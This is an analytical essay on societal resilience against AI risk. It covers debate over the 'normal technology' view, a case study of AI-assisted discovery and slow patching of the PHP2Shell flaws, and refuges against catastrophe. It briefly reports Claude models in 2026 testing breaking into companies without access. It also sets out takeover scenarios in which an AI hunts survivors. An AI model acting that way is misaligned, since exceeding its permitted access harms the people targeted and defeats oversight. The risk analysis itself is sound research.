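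These defences also work regardless of who is attacking. A well-protected power station is harder for a criminal, a hostile government or a misaligned AI to break into, so a government can protect it without first deciding which attacker is most likely. This is the strongest argument for these defences, because experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

They also argue that limits on who can obtain powerful AI are brittle. A country that relied on keeping a model secret could lose its main protection through a single theft.

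They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and direct measures such as early-warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth includes open model releases and competition between regulators, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but that advice does not work for open releases because nobody can reverse them.

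### Why critics reject it for superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several premises of this case, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning its goals with their own. If either premise is wrong, defences that take years to improve may come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. But in the 2026 testing incidents, the Claude models broke into companies that nobody had given them access to, so a system can sometimes do damage without first earning people's trust.

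Adaptation also requires societies to survive their mistakes. They learned to make roads safer through many accidents, and took decades to act against smoking after they understood the danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, societies could not adapt this way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, which is that work on resilience benefits from repeated practice but offers few chances for it. They suggest learning from today's smaller AI harms.

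In a joint article in *Asterisk* in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise but supports the same policy. It argues that defenders must not slow down because AI is so unusual and adversaries are improving their means of attack. But it also calls for the United States and its allies to keep control over the technology's direction, and open releases would make that harder.

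The case for making resilience the first priority is strongest when there are many attackers of limited ability, because one patch stops everyone who relies on the same flaw. A patch does much less against a single system that can keep finding new flaws, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's test network.

### The official position in 2026

Scientists and officials have given resilience more attention this year. The new edition of the Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May and has over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The 2025 edition divided research into risk assessment, development and control. The new one adds societal resilience as a fourth area, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions show prevention alone is not enough.

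Bengio and colleagues take their description of resilience from the International AI Safety Report: society should identify, resist and absorb AI risks, recover from them and adapt. They also cite Bernardi and colleagues on the need to combine many fields and kinds of organisation. Their research priorities include shared incident reports, faster patching of critical infrastructure and screening of commercial DNA orders.

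They also say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which weakens their reason for the change. Those incidents show that companies neglected prevention, not that prevention has reached its limits. The argument is stronger for openly downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

In September the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters that "you have to harden and build your defenses" and that testing alone was "clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). He was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Narayan was "much more focused" on cybersecurity, and thought the steps from present dangers to an existential one were "quite significant and severe". In these remarks he supported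 protection against cyberattacks but said little about how Britain would survive a global catastrophe.

### The PHP flaws as a test of fast patching

A few weeks later, organisations around the world had to protect themselves almost overnight against two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind around 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. In one, PHP could run out of its allotted memory partway through a request, keep half-prepared data, and later use it as though it were complete.

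The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) adds the first observed attacks.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer found the first signs of the memory problem |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP through an OpenAI programme |
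| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could exploit the problem |
| 17 October | Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaked |
| 21 October | PHP released the fixes |

AI helped most with discovery. In 2024, developers suspected an attack was possible but could not find one. Calif reported one in *PHP2Shell* 12 days after its audit began. According to Pearlman (2026), Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

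Repair was much slower. The PHP security team had considered several fixes since 2024, but each risked breaking other software or creating new ways to crash a server. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure". Even after August, the fix took 71 days. Pearlman reports that it involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code.

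The developers gave the fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly. The flaws stayed secret until their identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack, and the software company Chainguard released products that contained the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the release by citing reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not withstand scrutiny. An early release protects a company's own customers but can help attackers find the flaws.

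CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, told organisations to prepare to patch immediately or consider disconnecting their applications from the internet. Stanciuc's *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (2026) reports that several European governments took websites offline. Going offline was a sensible way to reduce exposure for a day or two, but few governments could do the same with a payment system.

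There was no initial wave of mass hacking. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the coordinated release but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Some attacks did succeed, and Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers with links to China compromised 24 firewalls. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The mild outcome cannot settle that question, because it could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small.

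Another serious flaw became public two days after the October patches, and PHP did not announce a fix until mid-November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). PHP then patched seven critical flaws at once, including one that existed because the original PHP2Shell fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP.

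The shortage of people to fix software flaws may become the main limit. According to the Singapore Consensus, new AI models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. If a team that received ten valid reports a month and could fix ten began receiving 110, it would add 100 unfixed flaws to its backlog every month. Whittaker notes that reports to PHP are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

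The case partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI that finds flaws to help defenders more than attackers. But according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, the OpenAI programme gave defenders access to models the company otherwise restricts. Their head start therefore came partly from the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. The head start was also short. Open models trail by three months at their closest, and the repairs took 71 days, which is most of that gap. Another year of indecision could have used up all of it.

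This evidence all concerns ordinary harms. The damage was to websites and networks, and defenders could still communicate, trust the source of the patches and withstand a day offline. A hostile AI able to threaten human survival might make all three impossible.

### Backup systems, resilient foods and refuges

If patching and repair fail, other measures can keep people alive without the systems they normally depend on. Backup infrastructure is the most widely useful, because hospital generators, manual water pumps and paper records would help after a storm as well as a cyberattack. They would also reduce the harm from deliberately cutting off the grid to contain an AI. But a generator helps only as long as its fuel lasts, so a blackout of several months would call for local power that does not depend on fuel deliveries.

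Resilient foods are foods that people can produce when ordinary farming fails. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce described many of them in the 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, including mushrooms grown on wood and edible bacteria fed on natural gas. Both could provide food without sunlight. But the bacteria need factories and electricity, so they would be more useful in a nuclear winter that left industry working than after an attack on infrastructure. Seeds, hand tools and ways to move food without fuel might save more people in a long blackout with normal sunlight.

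Philosophers disagree about whether to build refuges. Karim Jebari argued in *Existential Risks* (2015) for isolated, self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges. He thought they could protect humanity from unforeseen dangers, just as engineers' safety barriers work whatever causes an accident. Permanent occupation matters because a disease with a long incubation period could infect people before they knew they needed shelter.

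Nick Beckstead was more sceptical in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). People in government bunkers, submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. A new refuge would make the difference only in a catastrophe that killed all of these people, or left them unable to rebuild, but spared the refuge. Beckstead thought few catastrophes would do this.

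Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and a refuge for 5,000 people would prevent extinction in one case in 50. The refuge would cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points and save one living person in expectation. Almost all of its value would come from the survivors' descendants, so the case for building it depends heavily on how much a government cares about future generations.

For AI, the value of each measure depends on what the AI does:

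| Scenario | Backup infrastructure | Resilient foods | Refuges and isolated communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attackers disable power grids for months | Very useful | Useful if they need little industry | Rarely necessary |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pandemic | Useful if essential workers stay at home | Useful if farming or transport fails | Useful if people isolate before infection |
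| AI errors help to start a nuclear war | Useful outside the areas hit | Very useful in a nuclear winter | Useful if stocks last until farming recovers |
| An AI takes control and tries to kill everyone | Little use | Little use | Useful only if the AI cannot reach them |
| People gradually lose control but survive | Useful if it keeps alternatives to AI | Little use | Might preserve skills, but would not restore control |

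In the first three scenarios, the AI makes a familiar kind of disaster more likely or more severe, but there may be no intelligent opponent hunting for survivors. Jebari's argument applies well to these cases, because a refuge protects against a virus in the same way whether a person or a machine designed it.

Resilience is poorly suited to an AI that is trying to kill everyone. An underground shelter protects well against fallout, which doesn't target people, but an AI could search construction records, satellite images and food orders to find the shelter, then wait out the people inside. Isolated communities might be harder to find through computer records, but they are unlikely to have much protection once an attacker reaches them.

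Refuges could still help if the hostile AI needed people to keep it running, which is one of the limits Vermeer's team considered. A refuge with two years of food might outlast an AI whose equipment failed within 18 months, provided its occupants could then farm without outside supplies. A refuge would be of little use against an AI with enough robots to make its own repairs.
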